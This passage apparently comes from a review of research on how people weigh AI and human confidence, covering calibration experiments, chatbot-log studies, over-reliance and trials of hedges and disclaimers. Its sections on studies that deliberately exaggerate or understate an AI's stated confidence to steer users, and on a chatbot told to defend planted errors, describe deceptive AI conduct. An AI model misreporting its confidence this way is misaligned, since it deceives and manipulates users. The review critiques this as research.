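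Whether moving towards the AI's confidence improves calibration depends on where the person starts. If someone who is right 64% of the time goes from 74% confident to 78%, their overconfidence grows from 10 points to 14. If someone with the same accuracy goes from 90% to 84%, their overconfidence shrinks from 26 points to 20. In the middle block, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so for most people moving towards the AI made calibration worse. Before the AI was introduced, more confident people were also slightly more accurate. In the later blocks, confidence and accuracy were not significantly related.

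A confident AI can therefore make its users less willing to follow its advice, because people who feel surer of themselves stick to their own answers. Among people the AI advised, those with worse calibration tended to reject more correct advice and make less accurate final decisions. These are correlations, and poor calibration may have had other causes.

Half of the participants learned after each question whether they were right. Their confidence moved toward the AI's less than the other participants' did, and it was not significantly closer to the AI's in the last block than in the first. Feedback showed them how accurate they were, which they could not learn from the AI's confidence.

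The experiment had no group that worked without an AI throughout, and it used only one level of AI confidence. Most people started below that level, so part of the change could have come from practice making them more confident. Li and colleagues point out that some people who started above the AI became less confident, but that could happen without the AI's influence, because people with unusually high ratings in one block often give more ordinary ones in the next. A better test would vary how confident the AI appears while keeping its accuracy the same.

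### Understating confidence to teach people

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports one such experiment, in which 300 novices judged the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They saw the correct answer after each of their first 100 judgments and an AI's prediction after each of the next 100, then took a final test with neither.

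The AI was right about 94% of the time, and all participants knew this. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw a corrected version that was well calibrated and usually close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

The group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, with expected calibration error falling by 0.046, while the other groups' calibration barely changed. At first, all the groups were right about 70% of the time, yet almost half of their probabilities were either 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. The calibrated AI gave participants no reason to be less extreme, whereas the cautious AI showed them roughly how certain a novice should be.

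But these participants didn't get better than the others at telling the two kinds of cell apart, or at recognising which cells were difficult. They seem to have adopted the AI's general level of caution, which supports the idea that people's confidence drifts towards an AI's. The 100 rounds of feedback at the start hadn't corrected their overconfidence. Feedback may help people more with interpreting another source's numbers than with choosing their own, although the blood-cell task was also much harder than judging the simulated AI in the dot experiment. The researchers tested people only in one session, so we don't know how long the improvement lasts.

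### Exaggerating confidence to persuade people

An earlier paper, *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022), argues for misstating confidence in the opposite direction. Its participants classified paintings, city photographs, sarcastic comments and incomes. The "AI" advice they received was the average answer of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated. They knew the advice was about 80% accurate but got no feedback on individual questions.

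People changed their response after only about half of the advice. The researchers trained a model to predict when and how far people would move, then used it to choose the confidence display that should make their final answers most accurate. If *A* is the log-odds of the original advice, the new display has log-odds

$$\operatorname{sign}(A)\,(\alpha|A| + \beta)$$

This never changes which answer the AI recommends, but a positive *β* raises the confidence stated with every recommendation. If *β* is 1, that confidence never falls below 73%, even when the AI is close to guessing.

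In new experiments, people who saw the exaggerated version improved more on nearly all the tasks than people who saw the original version. Among British participants, final accuracy was 8.5 points higher on paintings and 1.7 points higher on cities.

Exaggerating an AI's confidence can improve people's decisions because they give good advice too little weight. Suppose a woman answers a two-option question and is 75% sure, although she is right only 56% of the time when she feels this sure. She switches only if the AI's stated confidence is at least 10 points higher than hers. The AI gives the other answer with a calibrated confidence of 80%, so she keeps her own. If their errors are independent, the AI's answer is 76% likely to be right, so she would have made the better choice if the AI had exaggerated its confidence to 85%.

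Exaggerating an AI's confidence helps less when the AI is hardly better than its user. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments, the advice was right 78% to 90% of the time, while people alone were right 64% to 73% of the time. The gains were largest where the advice was most accurate. In the three-city experiment, the AI was right 70% of the time and people 65%, so an overconfident AI had few human errors to correct and many correct answers to overturn.

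### The cost in honesty

Both methods improve one outcome by giving people a false number. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their AI can mislead users and say the method isn't suitable for practical use. The false number can also do harm when people use it for other decisions. For example, a patient who sees 85% instead of 60% may not seek a second opinion, and a doctor who sees 60% instead of 95% may overrule a correct diagnosis.

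The benefit of exaggeration may not last either. Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that people would keep reacting to the numbers in the same way, but people in the dot experiment learned to discount an overconfident AI within 50 trials. If users do the same with an exaggerated display, its designers will have to exaggerate further to get the same effect, and users may later discount an honest AI too.

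Li and colleagues warn that someone with a stake in the decision could use the same technique to steer people against their own interests. A company whose investment app earns a commission on each trade could describe the app's exaggerated confidence as a helpful nudge, and users would struggle to prove otherwise.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* rejects covert misreporting. It proposes keeping the model's calibrated probability available and openly labelling any altered figure as a teaching aid. That would remove the deception, but the experiment didn't test whether people still learn from lowered probabilities when they know the probabilities have been lowered.

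### Matching confidence to the user honestly

An AI's confidence can sometimes be made more useful without making it false. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) shows that even calibrated confidence can prevent a sensible user from making the best decisions. Suppose an AI gives each of 100 patients a 60% chance of having a disease, and 60 of them have it. Their doctor suspects the disease in 50 of the patients, of whom 20 have it. She doesn't suspect it in the other 50, of whom 40 have it. The AI is calibrated, but because it gives every patient the same chance, a doctor who treats the patients she suspects will treat the half less likely to have the disease.

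The paper calls an AI's confidence human-aligned if, whenever both the AI and the person are at least as confident about one group of cases as about another, the outcome is at least as likely in the first group. In the example, the AI could achieve this by stating 40% for the patients whom the doctor suspects and 80% for the others. Both numbers are true, and they are more informative than 60% for everyone. But the AI needs to know what the doctor thinks and how often she has been right.

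In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) had 703 people play a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. They then saw a calibrated AI's confidence and could change their guess. The researchers varied how well the AI's confidence aligned with the players' own by skewing which cards players saw. Players whose first guess was poor were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the best guess if they were in the better-aligned groups.

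Those groups also saw different cards, so alignment may not explain the whole difference. In a more direct test, the researchers kept the poorly aligned cards and adjusted the AI's confidence using data on how earlier players had responded. The adjustment removed some, but not all, of the misalignment and raised the share of best guesses by only about 2 percentage points.

Alignment might also make feedback more useful. Suppose a person has five levels of confidence and an AI has ten. Without alignment, the person may have to learn separately what to do in each of 50 combinations. With perfect alignment, they need to learn only five cut-offs, one for each level of their own confidence, and act on the AI's prediction when its confidence is above the cut-off. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez prove a general version of this in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*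 (2026). Over *T* decisions, with *H* levels of human confidence and *B* levels of AI confidence, the total loss from learning can grow at least in proportion to √(*HBT*) without alignment, but a learner with perfect alignment can keep it to the order of √(*HT* log *T*), however many levels the AI uses.

They tested this by running learning algorithms on data from two earlier experiments with people. An algorithm that assumed alignment could do better than one that didn't, even when alignment was imperfect. Nobody has shown that people learn this way, and the proof assumes that the learner finds out the truth after every decision. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic before the lab results arrive will eventually get that feedback, but someone who acts on a chatbot's answer often won't.

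## Records of real team discussions and chatbot conversations

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the questions, the partners and often the payments. Records of people playing an online game or asking a chatbot their own questions can show whether confident opinions also have more influence outside the laboratory. But nobody randomly assigned how confident those opinions were, so cause and effect are harder to separate.

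### A geography game played by thousands of teams

Fu and colleagues built an online game called StreetCrowd, in which players guess where a set of Google Street View images was taken. Each player first explores the images alone for three minutes, marks a guess on a world map, gives a short reason and says how precise the guess is. The players then lose access to the images and meet in a chat room, where they share one marker that any of them can move. The game ends when they agree on its position or time runs out. In about a year, Fu and colleagues collected nearly 12,600 team games from more than 5,800 players. Most teams had two members.

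Players stated their confidence by clicking one of four buttons, from "Could be anywhere" to "I know the region!!!". The buttons matched four levels of correctness: wrong continent, right continent, right country and right region. A player who claimed to know the country but had only the continent right was overconfident by one level. Players seem to have taken the buttons seriously, since those who claimed more precision had zoomed in further on the map.

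More than half of the players misjudged their own accuracy. The least accurate were the most likely to be overconfident, partly because the scale left no room for underconfidence when a guess was on the wrong continent, or for overconfidence when it was in the right region. Confidence still had a correlation of 0.46 with correctness, so listening to the surer player would often have made sense.

### Influence at equal correctness

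Confident players were right more often, so they could have had more influence because of their accuracy rather than their confidence. To separate the two, Fu and colleagues compared only teams with the same gap in correctness between their most and least accurate players. Even in teams where everyone was equally accurate, players who were more confident than their teammate tended to bring the team's answer closer to their own first guess.

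The correlation between a player's lead in confidence and their influence in these teams was 0.21. If both followed a bell curve and we picked two teams at random, the player with the bigger lead in confidence would also have more influence about 57% of the time. This modest effect is consistent with Zarnoth and Sniezek's laboratory finding that confidence adds influence beyond what accuracy explains.

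Teams did worse when their least accurate player was overconfident and surer than their most accurate one. In 37% of the 227 teams like this, the joint answer was further from the truth than the members' average guess, compared with 26% of the other teams. Some of the other teams had equally accurate members, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable. But among teams with the same gap in correctness, discussion helped more when the better player had a bigger lead in confidence.

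### More ideas from confident players

Confident players might gain influence by proposing more ideas, or because their teammates take their ideas more seriously. To find out, Fu and colleagues counted a word such as "sheep" or "alps" as an idea if at least two players in the same team had used it about the same puzzle. They also counted words from a list of geographical terms. More confident players introduced more ideas than equally accurate teammates. They also moved the marker more often, though they didn't clearly write more words. But a player's confidence was not significantly correlated with the share of their ideas that teammates took up.

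This differs from the confidence heuristic, in which listeners give more credit to a more confident speaker. Suppose one player proposes six ideas and the other three, and the team adopts a third of each player's. The first player contributes twice as many ideas to the decision, even if nobody cared who sounded more confident. But the count is crude, because it would treat a teammate who replied "I don't see any sheep" as having adopted the idea. Players can also gain influence on this measure without persuading anyone, by refusing to agree to any answer far from their own.

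Teammates may have found it hard to tell who was surer. In 747 pairs of equally accurate players, a program that looked at word choice picked out the surer player 58% of the time, and one that counted ideas did so 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Surer players were more likely to write "might" and "probably", the opposite of what people might expect. People may be better than these simple programs at reading a chat, but the result is another reason to doubt that players gained influence just by sounding sure.

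The comparison of equally correct players has two weaknesses. First, the four levels of correctness are coarse, so two players who both chose the right country but the wrong region could be 100 km and 600 km from the truth. If the more confident player was usually closer, some of the extra influence was deserved. Second, confident players may have had more experience with the game, or have noticed a better clue and given better reasons. Fu and colleagues suggest that an experiment could establish causation by changing how confident players feel.

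### What chatbot users say next

A chatbot's log contains no first guess from the user and no joint answer, so researchers have to look at what the user writes next. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 chatbot answers and the user's next message after each, taken from two public collections. ShareChat contains conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that users had shared publicly. WildChat contains conversations of people who got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to let researchers publish what they wrote.

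A language model sorted the users' messages. In about three quarters of cases (368,644), the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. The model labelled these responses "checking" if the user asked for a source or asked whether the chatbot was sure, "challenging" if the user disputed the answer or offered a correction, and "accepting" if the user carried on. Biswas and Lin count checking and challenging as scrutiny, which they found in 28.7% of the responses. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the checking and challenging labels, but nobody measured how many such responses the model had missed.

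Some conversations contained far more scrutiny than others. Among those with at least five relevant exchanges, the most sceptical tenth had scrutiny in over 70% of those exchanges. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than when they wanted writing help (5.2%).

The next table shows how scrutiny varied with an answer's features. A ratio of 1.10 for checking means that if users would have checked 100 answers for every 700 they accepted without the feature, they checked 110 for every 700 with it.

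| Feature of the answer | Checking, relative to accepting | Challenging, relative to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Confident wording | 0.96 (not significant) | 1.08 |
| Uncertain wording | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Mention of research, experts or reports | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Suggestion to verify the answer | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Web link | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

The ratios adjust for the topic, the length of the answer and the AI system, though the ratios for web links adjust for the platform rather than the exact model. They still don't show that these features caused the scrutiny. Someone who has already asked for sources is more likely to get an answer with a link, and may keep asking questions whatever the answer contains. A user who objects to a refusal may want the chatbot to comply without doubting anything it has claimed.

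The results for confident wording conflict. Across both collections, users challenged confidently worded answers slightly more often. But when Biswas and Lin analysed 11 of the models in WildChat separately, users scrutinised confidently worded answers less for six models and more for none. They describe the second analysis as exploratory, and the ShareChat conversations may explain the difference.

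Neither result is much evidence of how most confident answers affect people. The software searched for strong phrases such as "I am certain", so it didn't count plain statements of fact as confident, although readers tend to take them that way (see the section on language models). An answer that states a wrong date without hedging would therefore be in the comparison group.

Features of the answer were also poor predictors of what the user would do, with an AUC of 0.55, hardly better than chance. Predictions based on the topic, the type of request and the stage of the conversation reached 0.59.

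Users often had little information for checking an answer. About 32% of the answers mentioned research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The 32% figure is probably too high, because a reviewer rejected about a third of a small sample of these mentions. The 1.3% figure may be too low, because the collections don't preserve everything users saw on screen.

### Mistakes that users don't mention

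Biswas and Lin didn't assess whether the answers were right, and a low rate of scrutiny matters less if they were. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for failures in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. It found failures in 63% of the conversations, and in 79% of the conversations with failures, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. One of the most common failures was what they call the confidence trap, in which the AI gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it.

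"Accepts" is often a guess, however, because in 63% of the conversations the user wrote only one message. Someone who recognised a wrong answer and closed the window would look the same as someone who believed it. When Potts and Sudhof left out these conversations, the share of failures without any visible sign fell to 50%. AI models also assigned the labels, and humans did not check a large sample of them.

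The models in WildChat are old, so Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the users' requests to four newer ones. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that was almost inevitable because no users saw the new answers and could object to them.

WildChat's users may not be typical either. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that heavy users are more prominent in WildChat than in a random sample of Microsoft Copilot users. Users' silence is also hard to interpret in newer data from another chatbot. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude, the company's own chatbot, from one week in January. When Claude produced something such as a document or code, the share of conversations in which users checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower, and the share in which they questioned its reasoning was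 3.1 points lower. Users may have trusted work that looked finished, but they may also have tested code by running it, which wouldn't appear in the log.

### Signs of over-reliance in staged sessions

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) staged chatbot sessions with planted errors, so that they would know which answers were wrong and could see whether users accepted them. They asked 77 people to do three kinds of task with a chatbot based on GPT-4, with 15 minutes for each attempt. Participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers instructed the chatbot to defend its errors if anyone questioned them.

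Liu and colleagues measured over-reliance by how many of the planted errors ended up in people's summaries and travel plans, and by how much worse their rankings were with the chatbot than without it. A browser extension recorded every click, scroll, copy and paste. The researchers used software to group similar 10- to 60-second stretches of activity, and looked for groups in which over-reliance was unusually high or low.

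Five patterns of behaviour distinguished people who relied too much on the chatbot from those who relied on it less. People who kept more errors in their travel plans pasted whole paragraphs five or six times a minute without editing them, while those who kept fewer pasted less and sometimes revised the text. In the ranking task, people who relied too much on the chatbot went back to it for each item, while others read its answer once and made their own ranking. When summarising the article, people who kept more errors jumped quickly to obvious places on the page and moved large blocks of text, while others made small, precise edits. People who read the task carefully at the start tended to over-rely on the chatbot less.

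The fifth pattern is the most relevant to the chatbot logs. In the ranking task, nine people paused and then questioned the chatbot, but still relied on it too much. One of them asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant who disagreed with the chatbot's ranking discussed it with the chatbot and said afterwards that the chatbot had been convincing. Biswas and Lin would have counted such questions as scrutiny, but the questions didn't protect people from the chatbot's errors, because people asked only the chatbot.

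These patterns are correlations in a small group, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure or low motivation could also lead people to copy and paste. Participants had to use the chatbot and knew they might lose some of their pay if they didn't take the tasks seriously. The study also didn't vary how confident the chatbot sounded, so it can't show whether people would have kept fewer errors if the chatbot had sounded more hesitant.

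### From conversations to decisions

Suppose 100 people get the same wrong answer from a chatbot and 20 of them object. The other 80 may all have believed it, or 60 of them may have looked it up and found the mistake. Some may have doubted it but used it anyway because they had nothing better. The log would be the same in each case, and it wouldn't show whether the 20 who objected later found the right answer.

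No field record seems to link an AI system's stated confidence to whether its users' later decisions were right. Medicine would be a good place to look, since later tests often reveal the correct diagnosis. But according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the studies it identified didn't directly test whether the confident language of generative models makes clinicians more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

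The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment shows how strongly professionals can follow wrong advice after a good track record, but it was a simulation and doesn't isolate the effect of stated confidence.

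A hospital could start to fill the gap by recording what each doctor thought before seeing the AI's advice, how confident the AI said it was, what the doctor then decided, and what the diagnosis turned out to be. Analysts would still have to allow for how difficult each case was, because an AI is likely to be most confident about cases the doctor would have got right anyway.

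## Trials of ways to reduce the over-weighting of confidence

To find out whether people would decide better if a confident colleague or chatbot sounded less sure, researchers have to change something, such as the instructions a group gets or how an AI system words its answers. Field records can't show what people would have decided under those different conditions.

### Asking a group what it already knows

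Bonner and Bolinger (2013), in *Separating the confident from the correct*, had people estimate unknown values and state their confidence, first alone and then either alone again or in a group. They told some participants to try to recall relevant facts. Someone estimating the population of Texas, for example, might remember roughly how many seats it has in Congress.

Models that gave confident members more influence best described the decisions of groups that did not receive the instruction. For groups that did, the best-fitting models gave more influence to accurate members, and these groups also made better estimates. Confidence may still have influenced their decisions, since a best-fitting model only fits better than the models it was compared with. Some of the improvement may have come from members who remembered a useful fact and corrected their own estimate.

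Bolinger advises groups to spend the first few minutes of a meeting establishing who knows what, according to Idaho State University (2013). Most groups start on the problem at once, which lets outgoing members take over. Baumann and Bonner (2013), in *Is Your Team Using Its Biggest Resource?*, likewise report that groups weight information more appropriately when all members know who is expert at what. But members can be wrong about who the experts are, and the pairs in Mahmoodi's study gave each other nearly equal weight even after feedback showed them who was better.

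### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke's Classical Model uses a formula to weight experts. Experts first give ranges for quantities in their field that they don't know but analysts can check. Each expert then gets two scores. The statistical accuracy score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss at least as often through bad luck. The information score is higher when the ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

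Suppose three experts each give 90% ranges for ten quantities. If a range covers a share *f* of the plausible values, and we treat values inside the range as equally likely and do the same for those outside it, its information score is

$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{f} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{1-f}$$

| Expert | Ranges containing the truth | Share of plausible values covered | Statistical accuracy | Information | Weight |
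|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 9 of 10 | 50% | 0.651 | 0.37 | 47% |
| David | 8 of 10 | 25% | 0.264 | 0.95 | 49% |
| Emma | 6 of 10 | 10% | 0.013 | 1.76 | 4% |

Emma sounds the most certain but gets almost no weight. If the three experts then put the chance of a flood at 20%, 30% and 90%, the simple average is 47% and the weighted average is 28%. The full method can also exclude experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off. Confidence can still raise an expert's weight, as David's narrower ranges make up for his extra miss, but only if the expert's ranges usually contain the truth.

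In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 studies that used the method between 2006 and March 2015, for clients including the British government and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Weighting experts by their performance beat weighting them equally in 32 of the 33 studies, but this first test used the same questions that had set the weights.

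A fairer test sets the weights on 80% of the questions and scores the combined forecast on the rest. Performance weights then beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good. However, the result depends on the score, which multiplies statistical accuracy by informativeness. On new questions, the performance-weighted forecasts had only about 75% of the statistical accuracy of the equally weighted ones, and won because they were about twice as informative. A client who cared mainly about avoiding overconfidence might reasonably prefer equal weights.

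Earlier tests left out one question at a time, and their results were mixed. Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they expanded the set to 40. Colson and Cooke object that this kind of test is biased, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in the forecast for that question. The objection is sound, though Cooke invented the weighting method being tested.

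All of these tests use questions with known answers, but clients hire experts for questions that nobody can answer yet, and analysts rarely learn the answers to those. The method is also "fairly demanding", as Hanea and Nane write in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, so it suits a study of flood defences better than a weekly meeting.

### Selective and blanket caution

Most trials with AI systems try to make people more careful about accepting an answer. This caution can be selective, where people accept fewer wrong answers but still accept the right ones, or blanket, where they accept fewer of both.

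Blanket caution helps only if people would do better without the AI. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 questions, its user would be right on 60 by herself, and their errors are unrelated. If a warning makes her replace 20 of the AI's answers at random with her own, she can expect to get 12 of those questions right instead of 18. If she replaced only the AI's ten wrong answers, she would lose no correct answers and would probably get some of those ten questions right.

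### Hedging in the first person

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of hedged answers in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. In 2023, they asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw an AI search engine's answer to each question, and four of the eight answers were right. For some, half of the answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", and for others, half began with an impersonal phrase like "There is uncertainty, but". All participants could look things up.

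The last two columns of the table are rough calculations from the first two, which is possible because the AI was right half the time.

| AI answers | Same answer as the AI | Correct | Accepted when the AI was right | Accepted when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hedged | 80.9% | 63.9% | 95% | 67% |
| Half hedged, impersonal | 77.6% | 67.9% | 96% | 60% |
| Half hedged, first person | 74.8% | 72.8% | 98% | 52% |
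| Not shown | 58.4% | 74.2% | – | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy, while impersonal hedges had weaker, non-significant effects. Participants seem to have been selective in their caution. This is surprising because Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges carried no information about which answers were wrong.

A likely explanation is that the hedges made people check the AI's answers. In the first-person group, 34% said they had used their own internet search when the answer was hedged, and 23% when it wasn't. People can tell right answers from wrong ones by searching, even if the hedges don't help them do so. But the hedges only brought accuracy back to about the level people reached without the AI, when nearly all of them searched. Searching might have been less useful if the AI had been right more than half the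 time.

### Marking the doubtful parts

A single hedge doesn't show readers which part of an answer to doubt. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, May 2026) reports an experiment with 192 people that tested more detailed displays. Participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that was right on four. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the claims for and against the answer, with a score for each (the relation level). The fourth saw uncertain words shaded red.

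| Uncertainty shown for | Accepted when the AI was right | Accepted when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each claim | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays made people more cautious about wrong answers in particular. Shading words significantly raised agreement overall, by about the same amount for right and wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level marks reassure people. Readers may take the unshaded words as reliable, although a model can give a word high probability and still get the fact wrong. A word can also get a low probability only because a synonym would fit, as with "large" and "big".

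The diagram of claims didn't significantly change agreement, but it reduced checking. People clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without any display, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They may have treated the figures as a form of checking. Accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because checking didn't help much on such hard questions. One participant who reported checking carefully and feeling very confident got only half of the questions right.

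The displays differed in design and in the source of their figures, as well as in level of detail. The shading used the model's word probabilities, while the other figures came from asking the model how sure it was. Better calibrated figures could also have produced different results.

### A disclaimer, highlights and a missing answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three remedies in an experiment with 400 participants. People answered two difficult questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated how many beans were in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had arranged for the advice to be either good or bad.

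One group saw the advice with a standard reminder to verify it. Another saw it with uncertain words highlighted. A third saw reasoning that led to an answer but didn't state it, so they had to work it out themselves. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the LSAT questions when it differed from their own.

| Advice | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
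|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting words and leaving out the answer both significantly reduced switches to wrong answers. They also seem to have reduced switches to right answers, but not significantly. Only the disclaimer seems to have made people more selective about when to switch. It significantly raised the ratio of good switches to bad ones, from 1.17 to 1.62, but this was the only significant result among 12 comparisons of that ratio across the two tasks, so it may be due to chance. Final accuracy on the LSAT questions didn't differ significantly between the groups.

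On the bean jars, no remedy significantly improved the ratio. Leaving out the answer clearly made people more cautious about all advice, whether or not it was helpful. The share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and towards unhelpful advice from 85% to 57%. Some people may not have thought the last step of the calculation was worth the effort.

These results probably make blanket caution look more useful than it would be with a more accurate AI, because Bo and colleagues made half of the LSAT advice wrong. The rates in the table imply that if people disagreed with an AI 100 times and the AI was right 50 times, highlighting would prevent nine switches to wrong answers and seven to right ones. If the AI were right 90 times and people reacted in the same way, highlighting would prevent about two switches to wrong answers and 13 to right ones.

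### Different support for different tasks

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (April 2026) reported that the most useful kind of support depended on the task. Students solved either visual pattern puzzles or LSAT questions with an AI that was right on six out of ten. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw an explanation or the probability it gave each option.

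| Task and support | Accepted when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| LSAT, AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| LSAT, expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the LSAT questions, the AI's explanations helped people accept its right answers and correct its wrong ones. People who saw the explanations had a final accuracy of 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer. Seeing the probabilities seems to have made people more cautious about all of the AI's answers, and their accuracy was 47.0%. The model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so the probabilities were a poor guide to which answers to reject.

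On the visual puzzles, the group shown probabilities made the most corrections and the group shown explanations made the fewest, but the differences weren't significant, and each group had only 20 people. An answer counts as "corrected" only if the person found the right one, so the table leaves out people who rejected a wrong answer and then chose another wrong one.

An explanation can help if readers can follow the argument and find its flaw, as Trouche's students did with other people's arguments. But participants in the experiment by Bo and colleagues also saw explanations, and when the advice was left unchanged, they still switched to wrong LSAT answers more than half the time.

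### Changing the statement, the attention or the weight

Changing an AI system's stated confidence works only if the new statement helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI with high, medium or low confidence. Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when right answers came with high confidence and wrong ones with low confidence, but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed. Each puzzle carried the same confidence label for every participant, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gap. The helpful labels matched the correctness of the advice perfectly because the researchers knew the answers. Training models to state calibrated confidence, or matching their wording to their internal confidence, can only approach that match.

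Drawing people's attention to something other than confidence works only if there is something useful to find. Bonner and Bolinger's groups had relevant knowledge, and Kim's participants could use the internet. A person who can't check an answer can respond to a warning only by trusting every answer less.

Changing the weight directly doesn't depend on how people react, but it requires answers that can be scored. Cohen and colleagues tried a simple version for AI advice on the visual puzzles. Their rule took the AI's answer when its top probability was well ahead of the next one, and otherwise kept the person's answer. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. They applied the rule to answers they already had, so nobody has shown that people would accept being overruled this way.

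Of these remedies, performance weighting has been best tested against outcomes its users could observe, since a client can see how each expert did on the test questions. The AI trials scored people's answers, but no report of them mentions telling participants after each question whether the AI had been right. The dot experiment showed that people can learn from such feedback, and it might change how they respond to a hedge or a warning. Bo and colleagues warn that people may stop noticing a disclaimer that is always there. If an assistant is right 95% of the time and attaches the same disclaimer to every answer, its user will see it on 19 right answers for every wrong one.
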